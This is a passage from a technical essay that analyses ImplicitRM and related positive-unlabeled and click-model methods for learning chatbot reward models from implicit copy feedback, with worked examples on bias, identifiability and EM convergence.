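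This is reassuring, because the simulated feedback in Wang and colleagues' experiments violates the assumption. Their starting probability of action is 1 for liked responses and 0.5 for disliked ones, before they adjust how many liked responses receive a copy. That dependence can't bias the preference weights; it only means that ê no longer estimates the share of all readers who are disposed to act.

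The third assumption is the one that carries the theorem, and it is circular.

### Weights that depend on the answer

ImplicitRM computes the group probabilities from p̂ and ê, its current estimates. Dividing φ(liked, passive) by φ(disliked, passive) gives p̂ / (1 − p̂), which is correct only if p̂ = p. So, leaving aside the smoothing constant ε, the theorem's condition holds only when the reward model is already correct. An unbiased objective in the usual sense must match the ideal one for any p̂, including the inaccurate estimates at the start of training.

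How large is the bias before then? Write w_true for the correct weight on silence and w_est for the one computed from the current estimates. Then

average of L_pref − average of L_ideal = (1 − pe)(w_true − w_est) log( p̂ / (1 − p̂) ).

Setting w_est = 0 gives the bias of the naive objective. For conversational replies, with ê correct at 0.1 and p̂ set to 0.5, the weight on silence is 0.47 when it should be 0.89. The factor in front of the logarithm is then 0.38, compared with 0.81 for the naive objective, so even a poor guess for p̂ removes more than half of the bias here.

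But a guess that is too generous can cause a larger error than the naive objective does. If p̂ is 0.9 and ê is 0.5 for factual answers, the weight on silence is 0.82 when it should be 0.23. The factor is then −0.31, compared with 0.12 for the naive objective, so the error is more than twice as large and now favors high scores.

Elkan and Noto avoid the circle. They train an ordinary classifier g(x) to predict which examples have labels, estimate a single propensity c for all positives, and set the weight on an unlabeled example to

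[(1 − c) / c] × [g(x) / (1 − g(x))].

This formula does not depend on the classifier that the weights will train. But using a single c assumes SCAR, which the running example violates. The preferred estimate of c is the average of g over the labeled examples, which is 0.42 if the log holds equal numbers of factual answers and conversational replies. A silent factual answer then gets a weight of 1.28 and a silent conversational reply gets 0.14, but the true values are 0.23 and 0.89. A developer can at least tell that 1.28 is wrong, because no probability can exceed 1.

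Furmańczyk and colleagues also tried a rough estimate of the propensity that varies with x. The propensity lies between the copying rate and 1, so they took the midpoint. For factual answers, this gives a propensity of 0.74, close to the true 0.8, and a reward of 0.65. For conversational replies, it gives a propensity of 0.545 instead of 0.1, and a reward of 0.17 instead of 0.9. The midpoint is never below one half, so it must fail wherever people seldom copy what they like. But it did surprisingly well in their experiments on standard classification data, and on a diabetes dataset it beat the methods that refine the propensity over many rounds.

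A related result, also proved in the paper, is more usable than Theorem 3.2. If p(x) is a logistic function of the features and the estimated weights approach the true ones as the amount of data grows, the fitted reward function approaches the true one too. The weights no longer have to be perfect from the start, but their convergence still has to be ensured separately.

### The expected-risk objection

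Bekker and colleagues had warned about this kind of loss in 2018, in a side note to their paper on SAR. They call it the expected risk, which is the average loss when the model's own predictions fill in the missing classes. Its formula is L_pref with the true propensity e(x) in place of ê(x), so the warning applies even when the developer knows every propensity exactly.

The degenerate solution mentioned earlier, a model that scores every response 1, has an expected risk of zero whatever users really thought. Bekker and colleagues conclude that the expected risk is not an unbiased estimator of the true risk, and that the model that minimizes it is not expected to be the best one.

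The running example shows the effect at a score of 0.99. All figures are average losses per response, computed with the true propensities.

| | Factual, true score (0.6) | Factual, 0.99 | Conversational, true score (0.9) | Conversational, 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | 0.67 | 1.85 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Expected risk | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Negative log-likelihood, −ℓ | 0.692 | 0.928 | 0.3025 | 0.3030 |

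At the true scores, the expected risk matches the ideal objective, as Theorem 3.2 implies. At 0.99, the ideal objective is higher, but the expected risk is much lower.

ImplicitRM's stop-gradient keeps the optimizer from exploiting this, but it changes only the loss's gradient, not its value. A developer comparing two trained reward models by L_pref could therefore pick the one that predicts nearly everything is liked. Comparing them by negative log-likelihood is safer.

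### What climbing the likelihood guarantees

A good reply to the objection is that EM doesn't need an unbiased risk. It uses L_pref only to raise ℓ, the log-likelihood of the copies, and ℓ doesn't have that flaw. A score of 0.99 for factual answers implies that users copy 79% of them, but they copy 48%, so that score makes the logged data less probable and raises −ℓ.

L_pref doesn't reflect this because it is only one part of the bound on ℓ. The other parts are the propensity loss and the entropy H(q), which don't depend on p̂ while the weights are fixed, so each step can leave them out. When the weights change with p̂, those parts change too, and for factual answers they more than cancel the apparent gain.

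The last row of the table also shows that each response adds little evidence about the score when people rarely copy. With the propensities known, it typically takes about 13 factual answers to make the log 20 times as probable under the true score as under 0.99, compared with about 6,400 conversational replies.

EM never lowers the likelihood, and *On Convergence Properties of the Monte Carlo EM Algorithm* (Neath, 2012) describes what else it guarantees. If the estimates converge, then under a mild continuity condition they converge to a stationary point, where the slope of ℓ is zero. That point may be the global maximum, a lower local maximum, or a saddle point, from which ℓ rises in some directions and falls in others. Convergence to the maximum likelihood estimate is certain if, among other conditions, there is only one stationary point, but Neath warns that such conditions can be impossible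 to check in practice.

Neath notes that the result about stationary points needs extra assumptions when each round only raises the bound instead of maximizing it. ImplicitRM's single gradient steps don't maximize the bound. ImplicitRM also works on one batch at a time, so a step that helps with one batch can lower the likelihood of the whole log.

The match between the slopes of ImplicitRM's losses and the slope of −ℓ is not specific to copying. *Quotient EM under Misspecification* (2026) uses Fisher's identity to derive it for models with hidden variables, and *Homeomorphic-Invariance of EM* (2020) lists it as one of two fundamental facts about EM. Because of this match, ImplicitRM has only the guarantees of ordinary gradient descent.

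This also suggests a simpler explanation than Wang and colleagues give for why ImplicitRM worked best with small learning rates. The slopes match only at the current estimates, so a long step relies on a slope that is no longer accurate. Wang and colleagues explain that small steps keep the group probabilities up to date, which they consider essential for unbiasedness, but up-to-date probabilities can still be wrong.

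More importantly, ℓ measures how well the model predicts copies, and a model can improve at that while getting worse at predicting preferences. Suppose training on factual answers starts with p̂ = 0.7 and ê = 0.5, which implies a copying rate of 35%. One full round of SAR-EM raises p̂ to 0.76 and ê to 0.63. The implied copying rate is now 48%, which fits the log perfectly, so training stops. But the true p is 0.6, so p̂ is now further from it than when training started.

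Stronger guarantees need a narrower model. Furmańczyk and colleagues assume that p and e are both logistic functions of the features, with the larger coefficients belonging to p. Under some technical conditions, a sufficiently large dataset then has a local peak of the likelihood close to the true values. Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2023), in *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data*, use the same model and bound how far the fitted model's loss exceeds the lowest possible one. When the search stays within a fixed distance of the true parameters, the bound is proportional to the square root of log d / n, where d is the number of features and n the number of examples, so four times as much data halves it. But the loss in question is −ℓ, so this too is a result about predicting labels. It also describes the exact minimum, which an optimizer may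 miss because the surface isn't convex. (Without such assumptions, as both papers note, the labels can't determine p and e separately.)

Failing to reach the minimum is also a problem in practice. Furmańczyk and colleagues compared several methods on two artificial and eight benchmark datasets, all with logistic models. Maximizing the likelihood directly did worse than their other proposal, which alternates between two criteria, one for p and one for e. When every positive had the same propensity, the alternating method had the smallest error in its estimated probabilities on eight of the ten datasets. They suspect that the direct method was hard to optimize. These problems were small by the standards of language models, but they show that a sound objective can do worse than a less principled one that is easier to optimize.

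### Retraining with fixed propensities

Bekker and colleagues expect EM to work best when the classes are separable, which here would mean that everyone likes a given response or nobody does. When the classes overlap, they recommend keeping the propensities that EM found and retraining the classifier with a propensity-weighted loss, in which each copy counts as 1/ê liked responses. People disagree about most chatbot responses, so this advice would apply to almost any log, but ImplicitRM does not include the retraining step.

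If the reward model is flexible and EM has fully converged, p̂ already equals the copying rate divided by ê, so retraining with the propensity-weighted loss gives the same answer. If EM stopped early, retraining can save a lot of time, because EM converges slowly on conversational replies even when ê is correct, while the propensity-weighted loss has its minimum at 0.09 / 0.1 = 0.9.

Retraining also helps when the reward model is too simple to fit every response. As an extreme example, suppose the model must give all responses the same score, and half the log is factual answers and half conversational replies. The ideal objective gives the average, 0.75. Maximum likelihood with the correct propensities gives 0.62, because people copy factual answers more readily, so each one carries more information about p and pulls the score towards 0.6. The propensity-weighted loss gives 0.75. Real reward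 models are far less restricted, but ImplicitRM's is a small network on top of a frozen language model, so some of this distortion is likely.

Retraining can't correct errors in the estimated propensities. In the example where SAR-EM stopped at p̂ = 0.76 and ê = 0.63, retraining would divide 0.48 by 0.63 and return 0.76 again.

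## Whether clicks alone can separate liking from the habit of responding

SAR-EM stopped at p̂ = 0.76 for factual answers because its estimates already explained the log perfectly, and a longer log would not have moved them. The log-likelihood ℓ contains p̂ and ê only as a product, so copies can reveal only the copying rate

c(x) = p(x)e(x).

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the kind observed would determine its value. The copying rate is identifiable, but its two factors are not unless the developer adds some assumption.

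The choice is wide. Take any p̂(x) between c(x) and 1, and set ê(x) = c(x)/p̂(x). The product is then correct for every response. These are five of the infinitely many solutions for the running example:

| Solution | Factual answers (p̂, ê) | Conversational replies (p̂, ê) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.60, 0.80 | 0.90, 0.10 | Conversational |
| Naive answer (ê = 1) | 0.48, 1 | 0.09, 1 | Factual |
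| Everything is liked (p̂ = 1) | 1, 0.48 | 1, 0.09 | Neither |
| Truth with p̂ and ê exchanged | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.10, 0.90 | Factual |
| Square roots | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.30, 0.30 | Factual |

All five make the log equally probable. Users must like at least the 48% of factual answers and 9% of conversational replies that they copied, but they could like up to 100% of either type, so we can't tell from the log which type they like more.

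### Where EM settles

An algorithm still has to return something, and when the likelihood can't choose, the starting values do. Wang and colleagues don't report the following calculation, which applies their formulas to the running example. Suppose that each type of response has its own p̂ and ê, free to take any value, and that every round of EM refits both completely. Leaving out the smoothing constant ε, one round gives

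1 − p̂_new = (1 − c)(1 − p̂) / (1 − p̂ê)

1 − ê_new = (1 − c)(1 − ê) / (1 − p̂ê).

Dividing one line by the other shows that the ratio (1 − p̂)/(1 − ê) never changes. If p̂ and ê start out equal, they stay equal, and because their product has to reach c, both settle at √c. This value is 0.69 for factual answers and 0.30 for conversational replies, which ranks the two in the wrong order.

Different starting values don't fix this if all responses share them. The true ratio is 0.4/0.2 = 2 for factual answers and 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 for conversational replies, so no shared start can lead to both. Starting from p̂ = 0.9 and ê = 0.5, EM scores factual answers 0.91 and conversational replies 0.82. Starting from p̂ = 0.5 and ê = 0.9, it scores them 0.53 and 0.11. No shared start can put the two in the right order. With the ratio fixed, p̂ and ê can only rise or fall together, so the response people copy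 more always gets the higher p̂, just as it does in the naive ranking.

SAR-EM does the same. Starting from 0.5, it scores factual answers 0.65 but conversational replies only 0.39. ImplicitRM's small gradient steps preserve a quantity similar to the ratio (the log-odds plus the odds of p̂, minus the same sum for ê) rather than the ratio itself, and this also leads to the naive ranking.

The smoothing constant ε makes the starting values matter less, but it would cause even an algorithm that started from the true values to drift away from them. The constant is applied to p̂ and ê in the same way, so when ε is above zero, the estimates can settle only where p̂ = ê, close to the square root of the copying rate. For conversational replies with ε = 0.01, the gap between p̂ and ê shrinks by about 3% in the first round. With a very small ε, the drift would be too slow to matter.

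### Fewer features for the propensity

To do better, the developer must know something about p or e that isn't in the log. One option is to assume, as SAR-EM does, that only certain features affect the propensity. Bekker and colleagues explain that if those features take only a few values, the developer can sort the examples into groups within which the propensity is constant.

Suppose the propensity depends only on whether a response is factual or conversational. If users copy one factual answer 40% of the time and a second one 60% of the time, they must like the second 1.5 times as often. The same calculation works for any two factual answers or any two conversational replies, but it still doesn't work for a factual answer and a conversational reply, because each group has its own unknown propensity.

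Bekker and colleagues point out that closing this last gap requires an additional assumption, and they list several from earlier work. One is that each group contains some examples that are certain to be positive. If everyone likes the best answers in each group, the highest copying rate in that group equals its propensity, which would be 80% for factual answers and 10% for conversational replies. Dividing the average copying rates, 48% and 9%, by these propensities gives the correct scores of 0.6 and 0.9.

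If the best factual answers please only 80% of users, the highest copying rate is 64%, and the estimated average approval rises from 60% to 75%. The other assumptions on the list also attribute as much silence as possible to a low propensity to respond, so approval estimates based on them will tend to be too high when the assumptions are false.

Reinforcement learning mostly relies on comparing responses to the same prompt. If the propensity to copy depended only on the prompt, copying rates and the naive objective would already rank those responses correctly. A correction is needed when the response also affects the propensity, for example when one reply is a table that fits into a document and another is a few words of comfort. The developer would then need to find a property of responses that affects liking but not the propensity to copy. Factual accuracy might qualify, but a language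 model's embedding doesn't separate accuracy from format.

The logistic model that Rejchel and colleagues use restricts the shape of the two functions instead. The product of two logistic curves generally isn't a logistic curve, so the way the copying rate varies with the features contains information about both factors. This determines the two curves but not which one is the preference, and swapping them in the running example would reverse the ranking. The model therefore needs the preference to have the larger coefficients, meaning roughly that it varies more from text to text. The running example violates this assumption, since the propensity ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 and the preference only from 0.6 to 0.9.

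### The same item in several positions

Search engines can show the same document at different positions on the page, which gives them information that chatbots mostly lack. Researchers usually assume that a document's click rate is its relevance multiplied by the probability that people look at its position. If 30% of users click a document in first place and 15% click it in third, its relevance cancels out of the ratio, so people must look at first place twice as often as third. Another document that appears in both third and fifth place would extend the comparison to fifth place.

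*Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) turns this into an exact condition on a graph in which each position is a point and two positions are joined if at least one document has appeared in both. Relevance is identifiable, up to a common factor, if and only if the graph is connected. The chain of comparisons above shows that connectedness is sufficient. It is also necessary, because if the graph had two separate parts, one could double the relevance of every document in one part and halve the probability of looking at its positions without changing any click rate.

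To test this, Chen and colleagues simulated clicks on 1,150 queries with ten documents each, where the positions fell into two unconnected groups. They trained three standard methods and measured the correlation between estimated and true relevance.

| Method | Correlation, two groups | Correlation after connecting them |
|---|---|---|
| Two-Tower | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| DLA | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Regression-EM | 0.58 | 0.98 |
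| No correction for position | 0.52 | – |

Before the groups were connected, all three methods predicted click rates almost perfectly, with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸, so a developer who checked only the fit would have noticed nothing wrong. More clicks didn't help in tests with DLA. Connecting the groups took a single swap, which showed one document in a position from the other group. Regression-EM is the most relevant of the three methods because its update formulas match those of ImplicitRM with complete refitting, except that its propensity depends on position instead of text.

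Modelling more influences on attention can make liking harder to separate from the habit of responding. Chen and colleagues checked TianGong-ST, a large log of real searches. When position was the only influence they modelled, the graph was connected, apparently because the search engine had sometimes shown the same results in a different order. When they added the type of search result, the 20,704 combinations of position and type fell into 2,900 separate groups.

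The starting values also mattered when the graph was disconnected. On a Yahoo dataset with 5,000 simulated types of context, DLA reached a correlation of 0.75 when it started from the assumption that people look at everything, and 0.62 when it started from random values. Both versions fitted the clicks equally well, but both had a lower correlation than training with no correction, which reached 0.77.

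In ImplicitRM, the text itself determines the propensity. Each distinct text is therefore its own position in the graph and never appears in any other, so the graph has no connections. Chen and colleagues open with a warning about nearly the same case, in which every displayed item has its own source of bias and a model that gives everything a relevance of 1 can fit the clicks perfectly.

### Similar items and smooth models

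Exact repeats may not be necessary. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) studies a common model in which the log-odds of a click are the sum of a position effect and a relevance score. The model fits the clicks equally well if the scores of all documents in position k rise by some amount and the position effect falls by the same amount. But if similar documents appear in two positions, and the relevance score is a smooth function of their features, the amounts for the two positions must be similar. Otherwise, nearly identical documents would get very different scores. If the score can change by at most L per unit of distance in the features, the two amounts differ by at most 2L times the distance between the documents.

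Hager and colleagues tested this with MSLR30K, a dataset from the Bing search engine with 31,531 queries and 136 features per document. They simulated a million search sessions in which each query always returned its results in the same order. A linear model and a small neural network both recovered the true position effects from these sessions. A model with a separate score for every document recovered them only after the simulation shuffled some of the results.

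This argument requires similar responses to occur under different propensities. A language model gives similar responses similar embeddings, and ImplicitRM computes the propensity from the embedding, so similar responses have similar propensities too. Smoothness then only prevents the estimates from going wrong abruptly. They could still be right for factual answers and gradually become wrong as responses become more conversational.

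Hager and colleagues also warn that similar documents become harder to find as the number of features grows, and that deep networks can respond sharply to small differences. They suggest using fewer features and shallower networks when randomized data isn't available, but an embedding from a large language model has thousands of dimensions.

Simpler models have their own cost, which is that they may not be able to match what users do. Hager and colleagues simulated three such mismatches:

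- a linear model of relevance that was really nonlinear
- a model that saw only 100 of the 136 features behind the ranking
- a model trained on results in the order of expert ratings, which the features can't fully predict

All three models misjudged the position effects even when the results appeared in random order, and the errors grew as the order became more fixed. Giving more weight to documents in positions where they seldom appeared removed the additional error but not the error present under random order, and it had no effect when the order never changed. But when the model could match users' behavior and the effects were identifiable, how the search engine ordered its results made no difference.

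In a chatbot's log, the chatbot determines which kind of response each prompt gets. If it answers nearly every request for facts with a list, and the reward model's estimate of how often people copy lists is slightly wrong, this error will be mixed up with the effect of asking for facts. The two become harder to separate as the chatbot's style becomes more consistent.

### Choices between two responses

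When users choose between two responses, we don't observe whether they read both. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* shows that if people may consider only one option, and their preferences may influence which one in any way, then such behavior can explain any pattern of choices. The paper's theorem therefore requires everyone to consider at least two options. On a site that shows two responses, this would mean that everyone reads both, so the theorem doesn't cover users who read only one.

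Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, make progress by assuming more about how attention works. In one of their models, people either keep a default option without looking at the others or compare all the options. In another, each product has its own independent chance of being considered.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's method relies on a symmetry. If shoppers compare all products, raising the price of A by a dollar should increase sales of B as much as raising the price of B by a dollar increases sales of A. Inattention breaks this symmetry because customers who never look at rival products won't react when a rival becomes cheaper, but may start looking around when their usual product becomes more expensive. The size of the asymmetry shows how attention responds to price. In a laboratory experiment where people chose from known subsets of ten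 goods, the method recovered the participants' preferences and the probability that each good was available, using only their choices.

Chatbot responses don't have prices, but a deliberate flaw such as a spelling mistake could play a similar role. Suppose that voters always read the left-hand response, and go on to read the right-hand one with probability a, which may depend on how good the left-hand one was. If they don't read on, they pick the left. Then

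P(right) = a(r_L) σ(r_R − r_L).

Adding the same flaw to both responses lowers both rewards by the same amount, so the second factor does not change. If the right-hand response's share of the vote rises from 40% to 50%, the probability of reading it must have risen by a quarter.

Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, identify two weaknesses in this kind of test. The symmetry can fail even when everyone considers everything, for example if an extra dollar of remaining income is worth more to people when they buy one product than when they buy another. Similarly, a spelling mistake might do more harm in a formal letter than in a chatty reply. The symmetry can also hold when attention is poor. If 60% of voters read the right-hand response however good the left-hand one is, flaws won't change that percentage, so the test won't detect the 40% who don't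 read it.

Bhattacharya and Martin also prove that if people's limited attention stays the same when prices change, one can always describe their choices equally well by assuming that they consider everything and rank the neglected options last. This ambiguity doesn't affect their estimate of how much money would compensate people for a price change, because they show that demand alone determines that amount. But it is a problem for learning a reward model, which requires distinguishing responses people neglected from responses they disliked.

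### What may be choosing ImplicitRM's answer

ImplicitRM meets none of these conditions. Its two networks take the same input and have the same design, with hidden layers of 256 and 64 units. The formulas also treat them identically, since exchanging p̂ and ê only exchanges the two losses. The objective therefore doesn't determine which network is the reward model.

Even so, Wang and colleagues report that, on three simulated datasets, ImplicitRM explained more of the variation in hidden preferences than every other objective they tried. If the likelihood didn't select this solution, something else must have.

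The networks' starting values may explain this result. New networks usually give every response a score near 0.5, and the calculation above suggests that training would then take both networks close to the square root of the copying rate. In this simulation, that would reduce the error without separating liking from copying. Wang and colleagues remove copies at random from the liked responses, so every liked response has the same propensity and the naive ranking is already correct. Suppose half of the liked responses keep their copies. The naive objective would score liked responses 0.5, and the square root is 0.71. The correct score is 1, so the squared error would fall from 0.25 to 0.09.

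The small networks may also favor patterns that are easy to read from the embedding. Preferences are probably among these patterns, because the frozen language model that produces the embedding is by default an existing reward model. However, this helps both networks equally, and ImplicitRM also beat the naive objective when Wang and colleagues produced the embedding with Qwen3 and LLaMA2 models instead.

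Early stopping is a third candidate because, together with a very low learning rate, it keeps the networks closer to where they started. Wang and colleagues stop training after 30 epochs (passes through the data) without improvement, but they don't specify what has to improve. If they measured the match with true preferences, those preferences would have supplied the information that copies lack. If they measured how well the networks predicted copies, early stopping could not have distinguished between the five solutions in the table.

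A developer can test for this problem without knowing anyone's true preferences by training the model three times, with the reward network starting at an average score of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. If the runs predict copies equally well but score responses differently, the data did not determine the scores. Agreement between the runs would be less informative, since they could all share the same mistake. EM, for example, returns the naive ranking from every shared start.

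### Designs that would supply the missing information

A developer could learn more by experimenting with the interface, for example by giving a random selection of responses a more prominent copy button. If the button doesn't change how much people like the text, any change in copying must come from the propensity. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* reports a comparable experiment that varied how hard it was to consider the options. Consideration changed with the difficulty, but the researchers could not reject the hypothesis that preferences stayed the same.

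Suppose the prominent button doubles the odds that a satisfied user copies a response, and never leads anyone to copy a response they dislike:

| | Factual answers | Conversational replies |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity, ordinary button | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Propensity, prominent button | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| Copying rate, ordinary button | 48% | 9% |
| Copying rate, prominent button | 53% | 16% |
| Relative increase in copying | 11% | 82% |

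This result shows that not everyone who likes a response copies it, since otherwise no button could increase copying. The relative increase is also much larger for conversational replies, because more users like them without copying them.

If the developer knows that the odds doubled, the propensity with the ordinary button is 2r − 1, where r is the copying rate with the ordinary button divided by the rate with the prominent one. This gives the correct values, 0.8 for factual answers and 0.1 for conversational replies. If the developer knows only that the odds rose by the same factor for both types, approval of factual answers must lie between 53% and 60%, but approval of conversational replies could be anywhere from 16% to 100%. Asking a small sample of users whether they liked the replies would narrow these ranges.

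In products that list several suggestions at once, a developer could measure the effect of position with swaps like those of Chen and colleagues. Connecting K separate groups takes only K − 1 swaps. Chen and colleagues recommend swapping items that people click often, because these give more precise estimates. At the copying rates in the running example, a swap of conversational replies would need about nine times as many views as a swap of factual answers to give an equally precise estimate. The swaps would correct for position, but not for the effect of the text on the propensity.

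Logging a second action could separate liking from copying without an experiment. Suppose users can also share a response, and that among users who like it, sharing and copying are independent. Then

P(copy) × P(share) / P(copy and share) = p.

To estimate how often users approve of a reply, multiply the rate of copying by the rate of sharing and divide by the rate of doing both. Users' propensities to copy and to share then cancel. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If users copy 9% of conversational replies, share 18% and do both with 1.8%, the estimated approval rate is 0.09 × 0.18 / 0.018 = 0.9. But more active users would tend to do both, and if this raised the overlap to 3.6%, the estimate would fall to 0.45. Sharing a response to make fun of it would also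 distort the estimate.

Mouse movements are useful because users produce them even when they neither copy nor share. Chang and colleagues found that data on these movements greatly improved reward models' predictions of which response people preferred, but the models learned from preferences that paid workers had stated explicitly. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl recommend using records of where people look or point to help estimate the probability that someone considered an option, not as proof that they did.

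## Earlier objectives that reweight the feedback

A developer who has measured the feedback propensity e(x), perhaps by varying the copy button, does not have to infer it from the copies. Several older objectives take the propensity, or a single number that summarizes it, as given and use it to weight each copy.

### Inverse propensity weighting

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, borrowed a method from causal inference to train search engines on clicks. They score a ranking by adding up the positions of all the relevant documents, so a lower total is better. Nobody knows which documents are relevant, but the total can still be estimated from the clicked ones:

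estimated loss = Σ rank(d) / e(d), summed over clicked documents d.

Here rank(d) is the document's position in the new ranking, and e(d) is the probability that the user looked at it in the old one. If users click every relevant document they look at, a relevant document gets a click with probability e(d). A click adds rank(d)/e(d) to the estimate, and no click adds nothing, so a relevant document adds rank(d) on average. Irrelevant documents add nothing to the true total or to the estimate. This proof requires every relevant document to have some chance of being seen.

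This works without negative examples because moving one document up the ranking pushes another down. A reward model that scores responses individually can raise one score without lowering any other. If it trained only on copies, each weighted by 1/e, its average loss on x would be −p log p̂, which it could minimize by scoring every response 1.

One could add the silent users back as dislikes. Wang and colleagues say that the propensity-based methods they compared with ImplicitRM do this. The average loss on x is then −p log p̂ − (1 − pe) log(1 − p̂), and the score that minimizes it is

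p̂ = p / (1 + p − pe).

In the running example, this gives scores of 0.54 for factual answers and 0.50 for conversational replies. They are much closer than the naive 0.48 and 0.09, but still in the wrong order. The weights make up for the missing likes, but satisfied users who gave no feedback still count as dislikes.

*Unbiased Learning to Rank via Propensity Ratio Scoring* (Nan Wang and colleagues, 2020) identifies a similar problem in search, where inverse weighting still compares clicked documents with relevant ones that nobody clicked. This is harmless when the loss uses exact positions, since one of two relevant documents has to come first anyway. But training usually replaces positions with a smoother loss based on the difference between scores, and these comparisons can then bring the scores of relevant documents closer together.

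In simulations with expert-rated documents, Joachims and colleagues found that extra clicks hardly improved a naive model, while the weighted model approached the performance of one trained on the ratings. With few clicks, the naive model did better because the weights made the estimates highly variable. The method tolerated small propensities that were set too high, but setting them too low could make the model worse.

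They also tested the method on a working search engine for scientific articles. For a week they swapped the top result with a randomly chosen one from the first 21 positions, which gave propensities as low as about 0.12. A ranking trained on about 7,200 clicks, collected over three weeks, then beat the engine's hand-tuned one. Training a ranking requires only the ratios between propensities, since doubling them all halves every ranking's estimated loss without changing which is lowest, but a reward model trained to predict p(x) needs their actual values.

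Chen, Noh and Qin (2020) note in *Attribute-based Propensity for Unbiased Learning in Recommender Systems* that propensity estimates usually account only for an item's position in a single interface, which leaves out the effect of a chatbot's text.

### Positive and negative weights for each copy

Bekker and colleagues solve the problem of the satisfied silent users by giving each copy two weights. A copy counts as 1/e likes and 1 − 1/e dislikes, while silence counts as one dislike:

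L_PW = −(1/N) Σᵢ { Yᵢ [ (1/eᵢ) log p̂ᵢ + (1 − 1/eᵢ) log(1 − p̂ᵢ) ] + (1 − Yᵢ) log(1 − p̂ᵢ) }.

The second weight is negative whenever e is below 1. With e = 0.1, a copied conversational reply counts as 10 likes and −9 dislikes. For each user who copied the reply, nine others on average liked it but did not copy it. The log records those nine as dislikes, and the −9 cancels them.

| Out of 1,000 responses | Factual answers | Conversational replies |
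|---|---|---|
| Weights of one copy (like, dislike) | 1.25, −0.25 | 10, −9 |
| Likes from copies | 480 × 1.25 = 600 | 90 × 10 = 900 |
| Dislikes from copies | 480 × −0.25 = −120 | 90 × −9 = −810 |
| Dislikes from silence | 520 | 910 |
| Total dislikes | 400 | 100 |

Collecting the terms gives a shorter formula:

L_PW = −(1/N) Σᵢ [ (Yᵢ/eᵢ) log p̂ᵢ + (1 − Yᵢ/eᵢ) log(1 − p̂ᵢ) ].

*Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, by Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues, proposes the same loss for recommender systems. The loss replaces Y* in the ideal objective with Y/e, where e is the probability that the user saw the item.

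This objective is unbiased because the average of Y/e equals Y*, whatever the current p̂. A user who likes the response copies it with probability e, so Y/e averages e × (1/e) = 1. A user who dislikes it never copies it, so Y/e is always 0. Unlike ImplicitRM's theorem, this result doesn't require the reward model to be correct already, and it holds for the particular preferences in the log. But the developer needs to know the true propensity of every copied response.

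With an estimated propensity ê, the loss has a bias, which Bekker and colleagues derive. In the notation used here,

average of L_PW − average of L_ideal = p(1 − e/ê) log( p̂ / (1 − p̂) ).

Setting ê = 1 gives the bias of the naive objective. The score that minimizes the loss is pe/ê, so using an ê of 0.2 instead of 0.1 lowers the estimated liking for conversational replies from 0.9 to 0.45.

Underestimating the propensity is worse, as Bekker and colleagues also conclude. An ê of 0.05 implies that 180% of users like conversational replies, so the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as p̂ approaches 1. The score already reaches 1 when ê is 0.09, only 10% too low. The likelihood objective would give the same scores if it used the same wrong propensities, but its loss would stay finite.

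Even using the true propensities doesn't prevent this problem in training. A single copied conversational reply contributes −10 log p̂ + 9 log(1 − p̂) to the loss, which is −41 at a score of 0.99 and falls without limit as the score approaches 1. Most responses appear in a chatbot's log only once, so a large network could memorize which ones users copied and score those near 1. The proof of unbiasedness doesn't rule this out, because it applies to a fixed model, not one trained on the log.

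Small propensities also increase the variance of the estimate. Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues show that the variance from one response is proportional to p(1/e − p), which is 0.39 for factual answers and 8.19 for conversational replies. Reaching the same precision therefore takes 21 times as many conversational replies as factual answers.

Bekker and colleagues' error bound doesn't account for this effect. It puts the estimated loss within δ√(ln 40 / 2N) of the true loss in at least 95% of logs, where δ is the largest possible loss on one prediction. The bound doesn't include the propensity e, although dividing by e can widen the range of losses by a factor of 1/e.

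A counterexample shows that the bound can't be right. Suppose users like 900 of 1,000 conversational replies, a model scores them all near 0, and the cost is the absolute error. The true average cost is 0.9, and the estimate is the number of copies divided by 100. According to the bound, the estimate's error is at most 0.043. But the number of copies has a standard deviation of 9, so the estimate is off by more than 0.043 in about 62% of logs. Dividing the bound by the smallest propensity would correct it.

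The usual way to reduce the scatter is clipping, which raises every propensity below some threshold to that threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, the standard deviation for one conversational reply falls from 2.9 to 1.4, but the estimated liking also falls, to 0.45. Clipping weakens the correction for the responses with the lowest propensities, which need it most. In simulations based on film ratings, Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues found that the unclipped loss always performed better than the naive one, but only slightly when the bias was severe.

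In their experiment on real song ratings, Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues estimated an item's propensity as the square root of the ratio of its clicks to those of the most popular item. *Unbiased Implicit Recommendation and Propensity Estimation* argues that estimates based on popularity can leave the recommendations biased. The running example shows this problem. If we treat the two kinds of response as two items, their estimated propensities are 1 and 0.43, which gives scores of 0.48 and 0.21. Dividing a copying rate by a multiple of its own square root never changes which item has the higher average score, although it can reorder items for individual users.

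ExpoMF is an EM method that weights each log entry by the posterior probability that the user saw the item. Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues also argue that its loss is biased towards popular items, but their proof wrongly treats this weight as the same for clicked and unclicked items. With the correct posterior weights, the average loss on x is exactly e times the ideal loss, so the best score for each x is still p. The extra weight on popular items matters only if the model is too simple to fit every item.

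### One rate for every response

Estimating a propensity for every response is difficult, so most PU learning methods assume SCAR, under which all liked responses have the same chance of being copied. The developer then needs only π, the overall share of responses that users like.

Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, explain how this replaces the missing negatives. All responses together consist of liked and disliked ones. To find the loss on the disliked ones, treat every response as disliked and subtract the part that comes from liked ones. Under SCAR, the copied responses are a random sample of the liked ones and can stand in for them. This gives

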